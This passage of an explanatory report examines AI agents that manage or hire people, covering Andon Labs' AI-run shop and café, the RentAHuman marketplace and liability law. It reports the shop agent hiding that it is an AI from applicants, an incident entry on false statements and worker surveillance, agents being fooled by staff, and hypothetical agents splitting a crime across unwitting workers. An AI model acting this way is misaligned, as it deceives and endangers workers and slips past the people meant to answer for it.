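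Tang and colleagues recognise that people reply at unpredictable speeds, refuse, negotiate and have limited attention. They do not list injury, which was unlikely for people planning trips at a keyboard. A program can call a weather service 500 times a day without hurting anybody, but making a warehouse picker lift that often could injure their shoulder. For physical work, the description of a worker should include limits on hours and lifting, and the software around the agent should enforce them as interlocks.

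### The Human Tool experiment

Tang and colleagues tested their proposal with 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned a multi-day trip, and the other half outlined a story. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with each version of the system, and the order varied from person to person.

Both versions used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the same screen and software tools. In the ordinary version, the participant ran the job and asked the AI for help. In the other, the agent ran the job and consulted the participant at certain points, for example to choose between a cheap flight and a comfortable one. A program checked the travel plans against rules such as staying within budget, using valid flight numbers and eating at a different restaurant each time.

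| Measure | Agent in charge | Participant in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story quality, scored by a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Story comparisons won, judged by people | 61% | 37% |
| Mental effort in story writing | 70.6 | 87.9 |

Participants also reported less effort in travel planning when the agent was in charge, but that difference could have been due to chance. Some felt "carried along" by the agent's strong guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding points where people can check and redirect the work.

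The improvement in accuracy is large for such a small change, but it may not come from putting the agent in charge. The agent that could call the participant also asked about preferences at useful moments much more often than the ordinary version did. Testing a third version, in which the participant runs the job and the AI asks the same questions, would distinguish between the two explanations.

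The participants answered questions about a plan they were making for themselves. None of them depended on the agent for wages or had to carry out its orders, so the experiment is better evidence about planning software than about AI managers. Newer models would probably make better plans in both versions, which could shrink the gap between them.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs gave an agent much more authority in Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease and let the agent, Luna, "do whatever it wanted with it", according to the launch announcement quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

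The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says Luna had $100,000, a company card, internet access, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. Its instruction was to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to employees' schedules, without human sign-off. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported it to "the Board".

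Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. According to Fortune (2026), the company promised in its launch announcement that no one's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, and added "For now." People at the company can overrule Luna, so the shop tests an AI manager backed by a human employer.

Luna advertised the jobs on the website Indeed and interviewed applicants by telephone. Some received an offer after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who were curious about the project, because they had no retail experience.

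Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. It explained that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That may well be right, but it is a poor reason to withhold the information, because people who would rather not work for an AI need to know before they interview or leave another job.

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because of a location menu on the review site Yelp, and ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also reports that Luna made false statements about the store and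 surveilled employees. An AI wrote the entry's summary, which gives few details.

One employee told the online magazine Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and described his AI supervisor as "a damn near non-entity".

### The forgotten attendance policy

In August 2026, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed an employee for the first time. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the case as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The records suggest that Luna took a long time to act and needed a lot of help.

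Luna had written an employee handbook six days before hiring anyone, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by the news site The Decoder. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and more could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. On one of the 17 shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. The same person had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

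The dismissal took several steps:

1. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal, and to assess whether the employee was still suitable.
2. Luna found the rules but recommended only a warning. TechFeed describes this as a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls it a formal one.
3. A person at Andon Labs pointed out that the employee had already received written warnings.
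4. Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

People therefore started the process, supplied a missing fact and made the final decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. That may be true, but the company was prompting the agent and wanted to see whether it could dismiss someone. The case provides little evidence about what Luna would have done alone, except that it had done very little for months.

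A very simple program that counts late arrivals could have applied the first rule. If an employee is late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the late days are spread fairly evenly, the third comes at about the fourth shift, so the program would have sent Luna a reminder within the first week or two. The lab's explanation is that current agents follow direct instructions well but are weak at remembering things over long periods and acting unprompted. A firm can make up for some of this by scheduling the prompts, for example with a weekly check of the time records against the handbook. The check should lead to a conversation rather than automatic dismissal, since the cause of the lateness might be a cancelled bus or a sick child.

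Accounts differ on which language model ran the shop. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8, and the OECD entry from April mentions models from both Anthropic and Google. Andon Labs may have switched models between April and August, but none of the three sources gives a date for a switch. The lost rota and the forgotten handbook therefore can't reliably be attributed to any one model.

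### Seven models and the same decision

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven language models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of them recommended dismissal every time and that more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never recommended it. In a separate test, the older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

Three runs are too few to establish how consistent a model is. A model that recommends dismissal in 80 per cent of runs would recommend it in all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The replays also presented each model with a case to judge, so they did not test the harder part of the task in the shop, which was noticing over several months that there was a case.

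The models differed much less on hiring a replacement. The applicant's record gave several reasons for caution, including frequent job changes, but the models recommended hiring in all 21 runs. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed employee's behaviour, they recommended checking references first in 18 of 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get the job.

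This result comes from one applicant, who might have turned out to be excellent. But it suggests that switching models would not have made hiring much more careful, while a single rule from the employer determined the outcome.

Luna was also lenient about time off. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The lack of warnings is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's account, in which Luna gave the dismissed employee warnings and extra training for months, though TechFeed's figure may cover an earlier period. A human manager with reasonable staff might also approve every leave request, so doing so is not necessarily a fault.

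It is more concerning that Luna once approved a schedule of seven consecutive days, which may have broken California labour law. An agent that agrees to almost everything can harm an employee who asks for too many shifts, and it is also easy to manipulate. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes people at AI laboratories and technology companies trying to fool the company's agents, often several times a day. They mostly did it for fun, but employees would also have practical reasons to try, such as getting a Friday off.

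### No sales while the manager is offline

In June 2026 John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy something at Andon Market. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. According to The Next Web, the employee in the shop could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorized the staff to take payment.

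The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs. Payment links failed, instructions contradicted each other, some messages got no reply, and the mugs arrived broken.

The employee could presumably have taken payment and handed over the goods, but the shop had no fallback because its design sent every sale through the central controller. London's ambulance stations managed without their computer partly because staff could choose crews themselves. In a shop, the worst likely mistake is charging the wrong price, and a fallback requires far less, perhaps a price list, a card reader and permission to sell anything on the shelves.

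Andon Market had not made a profit by August. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to an SFGate report on a visit when the shop had no customers. The shop's losses may have as much to do with its location and its choice of goods as with Luna's management. To find out, Andon Labs would need to compare it with a similar shop that has a human manager.

### The Stockholm café

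Mona, the lead agent at a café in Stockholm, has a similar role. Fortune reports that it advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers without help.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week of stocktaking. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its stranger purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

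The mistakes resemble Luna's order of toilet seat covers. In each case the agent could easily place an order but had a poor process model of the room where the goods would go. The Stockholm staff corrected the model by objecting, which was safe because the consequences were small and the agent accepted corrections. They might have found it harder to object if complaining could have led to fewer shifts.

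These stories come mostly from Andon Labs, which looks for unusual failures as part of its business. Nobody has published a count of the ordinary orders that Luna and Mona got right, so the stories show which mistakes are possible but not how common they are.

### A marketplace for hiring people by software

A company employs the workers whom Andon Labs' agents direct. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, instead lets agents hire strangers for single tasks. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. A program can search for people by skill, place and price, post a task and arrange payment without opening a web page.

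For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 task listings publicly visible on 20 February. They used the account codes on the listings to work out how each one had reached the site.

| Route | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary website | 204 | 67.3% |
| Programming interface, with an access key | 52 | 17.2% |
| MCP connection | 47 | 15.5% |

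The last two rows total 99 listings posted through programmatic channels. Some of the accounts that posted them did so very quickly. One published 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation. But a person can write a script that posts 20 tasks, so speed doesn't establish that a language model chose them. Listings from an agent that operates a web browser would also be counted in the first row instead. The number of listings from autonomous agents could therefore be higher or lower than 99.

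Some of the tasks were odd but apparently harmless. One account posted a task to meet somebody outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 7:30 p.m. with a cold soft drink. Another offered $90 for a robot body design, and the task description included "I need a body".

To identify abuse, the two researchers separately labelled all 303 listings as relevant to security or not. They discussed the 24 on which they disagreed, and counted a listing as harmless if they still could not agree. They then sorted the abusive listings into six classes: fraudulent accounts, impersonation, information gathering, fake social media activity, evasion of login checks and abuse of referral bonuses. The median listing on the site offered $25 per worker.

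The totals call for some caution. The six classes contain 35 entries, but the paper's test of screening rules counts 51 abusive listings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It reports an agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) of 0.86, but with 24 disagreements and about a sixth of the listings abusive, the score should be closer to 0.7. That is still reasonable agreement, but it leaves more doubt about borderline cases. At least seven of the 12 information-gathering listings asked people to call a public library to confirm its opening hours, and these requests may have been entirely innocent.

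Even 51 of 303 is about 17 per cent, compared with roughly 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary hiring site, that involved abuse in earlier research cited by Mehta and Deshkumar. The studies used different definitions, but the comparison gives no reason to think that software customers are worse than human ones. In the RentAHuman study, the researchers found direct evidence of people misusing the site, but only suggestive evidence of agents exceeding their owners' wishes. They found no cases of attackers hijacking an agent to post tasks.

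It is also unclear how much of this work anyone did. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, and requesters had filled less than 3 per cent of them. More than half of the listings dated from the site's first days, when many people were probably just trying it out.

Seven simple screening rules, such as looking for certain words or for many low-paid openings, caught all 51 abusive listings and flagged only one harmless one. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling these same listings, so the rules would almost certainly do worse on new ones. Anyone who knew the rules could also reword a task to avoid them. Still, such checks are easy to run, and the site appeared to have no moderation at the time.

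### Workers who cannot tell who employs them

Each RentAHuman listing had a field for the type of customer. It read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Account names could change, and one account used three names. A worker therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a task came from a person, a language-model agent or a simple script.

One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid. The site held customers' money until a task was complete, but only once the customer had accepted a worker, so a customer could get the work done during the application without paying. The researchers suspect that this was common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no worker as hired. A single trial cannot confirm it, and customers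 may have closed listings they no longer wanted.

Mehta and Deshkumar want the site to label automated customers correctly and stop them from closing a task without paying for the work or formally rejecting it. The labels would help workers most if they also named a person or company to contact, since "Posted by an AI agent" gives a worker who is injured on a task no one to reach.

### How splitting a job hides its purpose

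Workers on such a site see an instruction but not the plan it belongs to. Suppose one worker's task is to ask a flower shop when a certain employee finishes work, and another's is to deliver a parcel there at that time. Each task is ordinary, and together they might be part of a birthday surprise, or they might help someone who is stalking the employee. Neither worker received the information that would have raised suspicion, and neither lied or ignored a warning.

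A rough calculation shows how much the split matters. Suppose one in 1,000 such pairs of tasks serves a harmful plan, and each task looks the same whether the plan is harmful or not. A worker who sees one task can only estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that, seen together, the details of the two tasks form a pattern 50 times as common in harmful plans as in innocent ones. Somebody who sees both can calculate:

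odds of harm = (1 ÷ 999) × 50 ≈ 0.05

That is a risk of about 5 per cent, enough to justify a question before anyone delivers the parcel. Most of the people questioned would be planning something innocent, so refusing every such pair would be excessive.

Employers have always been able to divide work this way, and fraudsters do it too. An agent makes it easier because it can write the separate instructions, find the workers and combine their replies without a human organiser who might have second thoughts. The agent may not have access to the whole plan either, if its owner has divided the plan among several agents.

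If tasks come from one account, the marketplace can compare them better than any worker can. Changing names and using several accounts make this harder. Mehta and Deshkumar also propose that software connecting agents to such sites should require a person to approve high-risk tasks. This would help an honest owner whose agent has misunderstood a goal, but a dishonest owner would approve the task anyway. Giving workers a reason for each task has a similar weakness, because the reason can be false, but it would give them something to check. A false reason in writing could also matter later if a court has to decide what a worker knew.

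Explaining a task's purpose is useful even when the agent is honest, because people who know the purpose can correct mistakes. The baristas at the Stockholm café objected to the 120 eggs because they knew that the eggs were for cooking and that the café had no stove. Someone paid only to carry the eggs to the door would have had no reason to object.

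## Who answers for harm: blame, liability and law

If the parcel in the flower-shop example helps a stalker, the police can easily find the person who carried it. They may never find the person who wanted it delivered, and the program that split the plan into tasks can't go to prison. A similar problem arises whenever a central controller and several people each carry out part of a harmful action.

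Answering for harm can mean accepting moral blame, paying compensation or facing punishment, and these often fall to different people. A manufacturer may have to compensate someone injured by a defective robot even if nobody at the company did anything blameworthy.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argues, as summarised in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), that people normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine's errors because the manufacturer controls how it behaves. But an autonomous algorithm can act in ways the manufacturer could not foresee, and it is hard to justify blaming the manufacturer for behaviour it did not control. He concludes that society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

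Liability depends heavily on whether a person must foresee the specific harm or only the general risk. Someone who keeps a wolf can't predict whom it will bite, but can predict that it may bite someone. Krook suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for harm without proof of fault. Like the wolf's keeper, Andon Labs could not have predicted the specific mistake, an order for 120 eggs at a café with no stove, but it expected its agents to make odd mistakes and was running the shops partly to find them.

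Some philosophers deny that a responsibility gap has to exist. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people decide who must answer for a technology, and can insist that engineers not release a machine until they understand it well enough. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people hold each other responsible in several ways, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a penalty, and can still do so when a machine is involved.

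A defender of Matthias can reply that choosing someone to answer for harm is different from finding someone who deserves blame. A firm could pay an employee to take the blame for every accident, but the employee would not deserve it. This reply works well for moral blame but is weaker for compensation, because the victim mainly needs somebody who can pay.

Few of the failures in ambulance dispatch, aviation and self-driving cars fit Matthias's argument. London's managers put a dispatch system with 81 known problems into full use. Engineers had known about the fault in the collision-avoidance software before the Überlingen collision, and Uber's engineers had deliberately suppressed emergency braking. Language-model agents fit the argument better, because their suppliers can't list in advance everything the agents might order a person to do.

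### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined cases where people blame the wrong person. She compared operators to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

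One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and the aircraft's warnings were confusing.

Two cases fit Elish's description. With only circumstantial evidence, the London Ambulance Service's managers blamed crews for misusing the dispatch system. After the loss of the F-18, an Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director.

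But the nearest person is sometimes at fault. A driver who ignores a clear warning for 20 seconds has done something wrong, even if the car's software also failed. Elish describes where blame tends to fall, so deciding whether that blame is unfair requires a separate standard for how much control a person must have had to deserve it.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed such a standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written against the background of a debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions:

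- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or operation understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

If a dispatch computer sends a district's last ambulance to a sprained ankle, it fails the tracking condition because the assignment doesn't account for a good reason to keep the ambulance free. A dispatcher who had 10 seconds to veto an assignment that took 40 seconds to check can't fairly be held responsible for the result. But the manager who set the 10-second limit may satisfy the tracing condition, despite never having touched the controls.

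This is a better guide than asking who pressed the last button, but it has limits. Both conditions are matters of degree, and people may disagree about which reasons the system should respond to. Tracing may also lead to several people, and it doesn't determine how much blame each deserves.

### The Skyguide convictions

In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, gave its verdict on eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, over the Überlingen collision. Swissinfo reports that the defendants were middle managers, an air traffic controller and four technicians, all accused of negligent homicide. The court gave three of them suspended 12-month prison sentences, fined one 13,500 Swiss francs and acquitted the other four.

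DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports that the judge said the managers had not taken enough care when they left one air traffic controller in charge of the airspace. The defendant who was fined had been in charge of the maintenance work that night. DW also reports a 90-day jail sentence for this defendant, while The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* puts the fine at only 150 francs. Swiss courts can set a fine as a daily amount multiplied by a number of days, and 90 × 150 is 13,500, so all three reports probably describe the same fine.

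The managers had blamed the air traffic controllers' unprofessional conduct, but the judge replied that none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that somebody else might have prevented the disaster. This reasoning addresses what Krook calls the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual seems responsible. Under the judge's approach, each person is responsible for their own carelessness, even if others were careless too.

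The verdict supports the tracing condition. The convicted managers knew, or should have known, how the night shift worked, and they had the authority to put a second person on duty. Paterson (2007), in *Four guilty of manslaughter over air crash*, reports that those acquitted included the air traffic controller who was on a break at the time, so the court did not simply blame the lowest-ranking people involved.

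Swiss prosecutors might have charged the controller, but a father who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in 2004, before he could be tried. The case is also a poor test of Matthias's argument, because the collision-avoidance computer did not learn and the managers' mistake concerned staffing.

In 2006 a court in Constance held the German state civilly liable for the disaster, although none of its officials had given an order that night. The court found that Germany had never validly transferred the job of securing that airspace to Switzerland (DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006)). Germany appealed, and the parties later settled.

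### The Tempe plea

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for the Tempe crash. A grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The operator could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road, so she had more control than Elish's account assumes. But nobody at Uber was criminally charged for removing the second operator or for the company's other safety failings, so she alone took the criminal blame. That outcome supports Elish's account of how blame shifts to the human operator.

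The Uber case gives much less support to the idea of a responsibility gap. The software suppressed braking as its designers had programmed it to, and Uber already knew that some operators used their phones. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, the outcome could be traced to the managers and engineers as well as the operator.

Finding people who contributed is easier than proving a crime. In US negligence law, a well-known test compares the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if:

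B < P × L

Suppose a second operator costs $60,000 a year for each car and reduces the yearly chance of a death from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If a death is valued as a loss of $10 million, the expected benefit is 0.009 × $10 million, or $90,000. This is more than the operator costs, so leaving out the second operator is negligent. A court would seldom have such exact numbers. A criminal conviction for negligence requires a much more serious departure from reasonable care, which a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

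The two cases differ in country, charges and evidence, so they can't show which legal system treats operators more fairly. Neither ended with a company being convicted of a crime. The Swiss court examined what individual managers had done, while in Arizona only the operator faced criminal charges.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

Much of the newer law is meant to establish who is responsible before a death leads to a criminal trial, by requiring a person to oversee the computer's decisions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is the most detailed example. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work requested by customers, such as food delivery and taxi apps.

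| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 7 | Platforms must not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while they are not working or offering to work |
| 9 | Platforms must explain what they monitor, what their systems decide and which factors matter most |
| 10 | Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, using trained staff with authority to override them; only a human may suspend or end an account |
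| 11 | Workers can get an explanation and request a review, with a written reply within two weeks |
| 12 | Platforms must assess risks of accidents, strain and mental harm, and must not put undue pressure on workers |
| 21 | Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information |

Article 10 comes close to Flemisch and colleagues' principle that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. Overseers must have competence, training and authority, and the platform may not punish them for using that authority. But the article sets no minimum time for a decision. A person who approves 200 suspensions an hour has 18 seconds for each, and could formally comply without understanding any of them.

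Article 11 is also awkward because the deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for replying to a request for review. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she requests a review on 11 March. The platform has until 25 March to reply. But if the suspension infringed her rights, the platform had to correct the decision by 15 March, two weeks after making it. A courier who wants a correction on time should therefore request a review immediately.

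Articles 7 to 11 generally protect self-employed people as well as employees, although Article 11 excludes some who count as business users. The safety duties in Article 12 cover only platform workers with an employment relationship. Article 5 makes that relationship easier to establish, because if the facts indicate direction and control, the platform must prove that the person is not an employee. Fines for breaking Articles 7 to 11 can reach the maximum in EU data protection law, €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 12.

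EU countries had to write the directive's rules into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia among the four, and report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The fourth country seems to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). In the other countries, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until it is written into national law.

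The directive mostly does not cover warehouse pickers, because an ordinary employer that uses software to manage its own staff is not a platform. This leaves out many workplaces. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 survey of 6,047 managers in which 90 per cent of those in the US, and an average of 79 per cent in the European countries, worked at firms with at least one algorithmic management tool. EU data protection law gives everyone some protection against fully automated decisions with serious effects, but a firm may be able to argue that a decision was not fully automated because a person briefly approved it.

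### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU AI Act covers ordinary employers too. It classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to hire or dismiss people, evaluate their performance, or assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design each high-risk system so that people can understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

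These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period.

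The delay gives companies and standards bodies more time to prepare. It also lets a warehouse use software to rank and assign its workers for another year without meeting the Act's oversight duties. Employers still have to follow existing safety, discrimination and data protection law.

### Machinery and defective products

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The Omnibus changed how it fits with the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers feared the two would overlap and chose a "sectoral approach", in which machinery law covers AI inside machines. The European Commission still has to add the detailed AI duties. Until then, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers can rely on suitable standards written for the AI Act, and the machinery law's essential safety requirements apply in full.

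Under these requirements, a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns must stay within its defined task and movement space. An autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from a distance and stop the machine or move it to safety. These rules govern what a manufacturer may sell, so an injured worker must seek compensation under other law.

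The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability. A victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product (Article 4), so the supplier of a central controller can be liable along with the robot's manufacturer. Under Article 7, a court considers how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety.

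Under Articles 9 and 10, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order disclosure of evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This helps claimants in cases involving a learning system, because even its supplier may be unable to reconstruct exactly why it acted as it did.

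Article 13 limits the moral crumple zone. If a robot's defect and an operator's mistake together injure a visitor, the manufacturer can't reduce the visitor's compensation by blaming the operator, though it may try to recover some of the money afterwards. But if the operator is hurt, the court may reduce the compensation because of the operator's own fault. A worker who tapes over a gate switch because the machine jams 50 times a shift could lose part of the compensation.

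Strict liability reduces the practical effect of Matthias's gap because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the exact harm. But a company can still escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law rules out this defence. The directive also mainly covers injury, private property and data, so a courier who loses a week's pay to a bad algorithm has to rely on employment or contract law.

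### Self-driving cars in Britain and automated managers in US states

Britain has chosen to move responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised self-driving car to have a company that answers for how it drives. Under section 47, the person in the seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. This immunity ends after a proper request to take over and a suitable transition period. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

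A car with nobody able to take over needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. Companies and their senior managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information about safety. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays accident victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

The British government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The system would not have helped the Tempe operator, because the immunity covers authorised cars, and hers was experimental and she was supposed to watch it. For ordinary customers, it is probably the clearest existing answer to the moral crumple zone. Much will depend on the length of the transition period. If the law allowed only five seconds, a driver who needs 10 would again be held responsible without being able to act in time.

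US states have been less consistent. In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers and required a human review. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, calling its restrictions too broad. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, and forbids uses that discriminate. Separate state quota laws cover the pace of warehouse work.

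OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* notes that a human was involved in the final decision to dismiss an employee at Andon Market, so a rule like California's might have changed little there. The rule would matter more to a firm that dismisses hundreds of people a month.

### A global convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted the first binding global standards for platform workers. The vote was 406 to 8, with 38 abstentions, and the United States voted against (Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*).

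The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires platforms to tell people, before hiring them, about automated systems (Article 13). Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work, and a review if the platform withholds pay or closes their account (Article 15). On these decisions, the convention is weaker than the EU directive, which requires a human to make the decision to close an account. The convention provides for review only "as appropriate" and requires countries to ensure "appropriate human involvement".

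Article 5 is more ambitious. Workers, whether or not they are employees, must be able to leave a situation without undue consequences if they reasonably believe it poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. A controller that automatically lowers the rating of anyone who abandons a job would need a way for workers to report danger without affecting their rating.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect 12 months after the second ratification. It therefore can't be in force before June 2027.

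### Agents that hire unwitting people

All these laws assume that an investigator can find a company behind the controller. Krook considers an AI agent that organises a crime and hires people through a website to do the physical parts. In his example, separate workers buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage, find the location of a sports event and buy tickets to it. As in the flower-shop example, each task is legal by itself, but together they form a plan for an attack.

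English criminal law generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Someone who performs the act without knowing what it is for may be an "innocent agent". Krook cites an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she gave it to their child, who died. The husband, not the wife, was guilty of murder. If a person uses an AI agent and five unwitting workers to carry out an attack, the law can likewise treat that person as the attacker.

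This reasoning breaks down if no person planned the crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with hired help. The user and the developer did not intend it, the workers may have known nothing, and the agent has no legal personality. Krook works through five scenarios:

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
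| The agent exceeds a lawful request | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| The user requests a crime | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users share an agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents hire each other and people | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

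He also counts the AI agent as a party in each scenario, which makes 20 possible outcomes. He finds one party clearly liable, 10 whose liability depends on the facts and nine who are not liable. Five of those nine are the AI agent itself, which no court could convict. A scenario leaves a real gap only if every person in it escapes liability. When the user is merely unidentified, somebody may well be guilty, but the police lack the evidence to identify them.

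Krook may understate the gap because he relies on an older rule that made a person liable for a partner's further crime if they had foreseen it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016 and held that foresight is only evidence of intent, so a user who thought the agent might do something worse is not automatically guilty of it. But Krook overstates the gap in another respect, because helping or encouraging a crime can be an offence in England even if nobody commits the crime.

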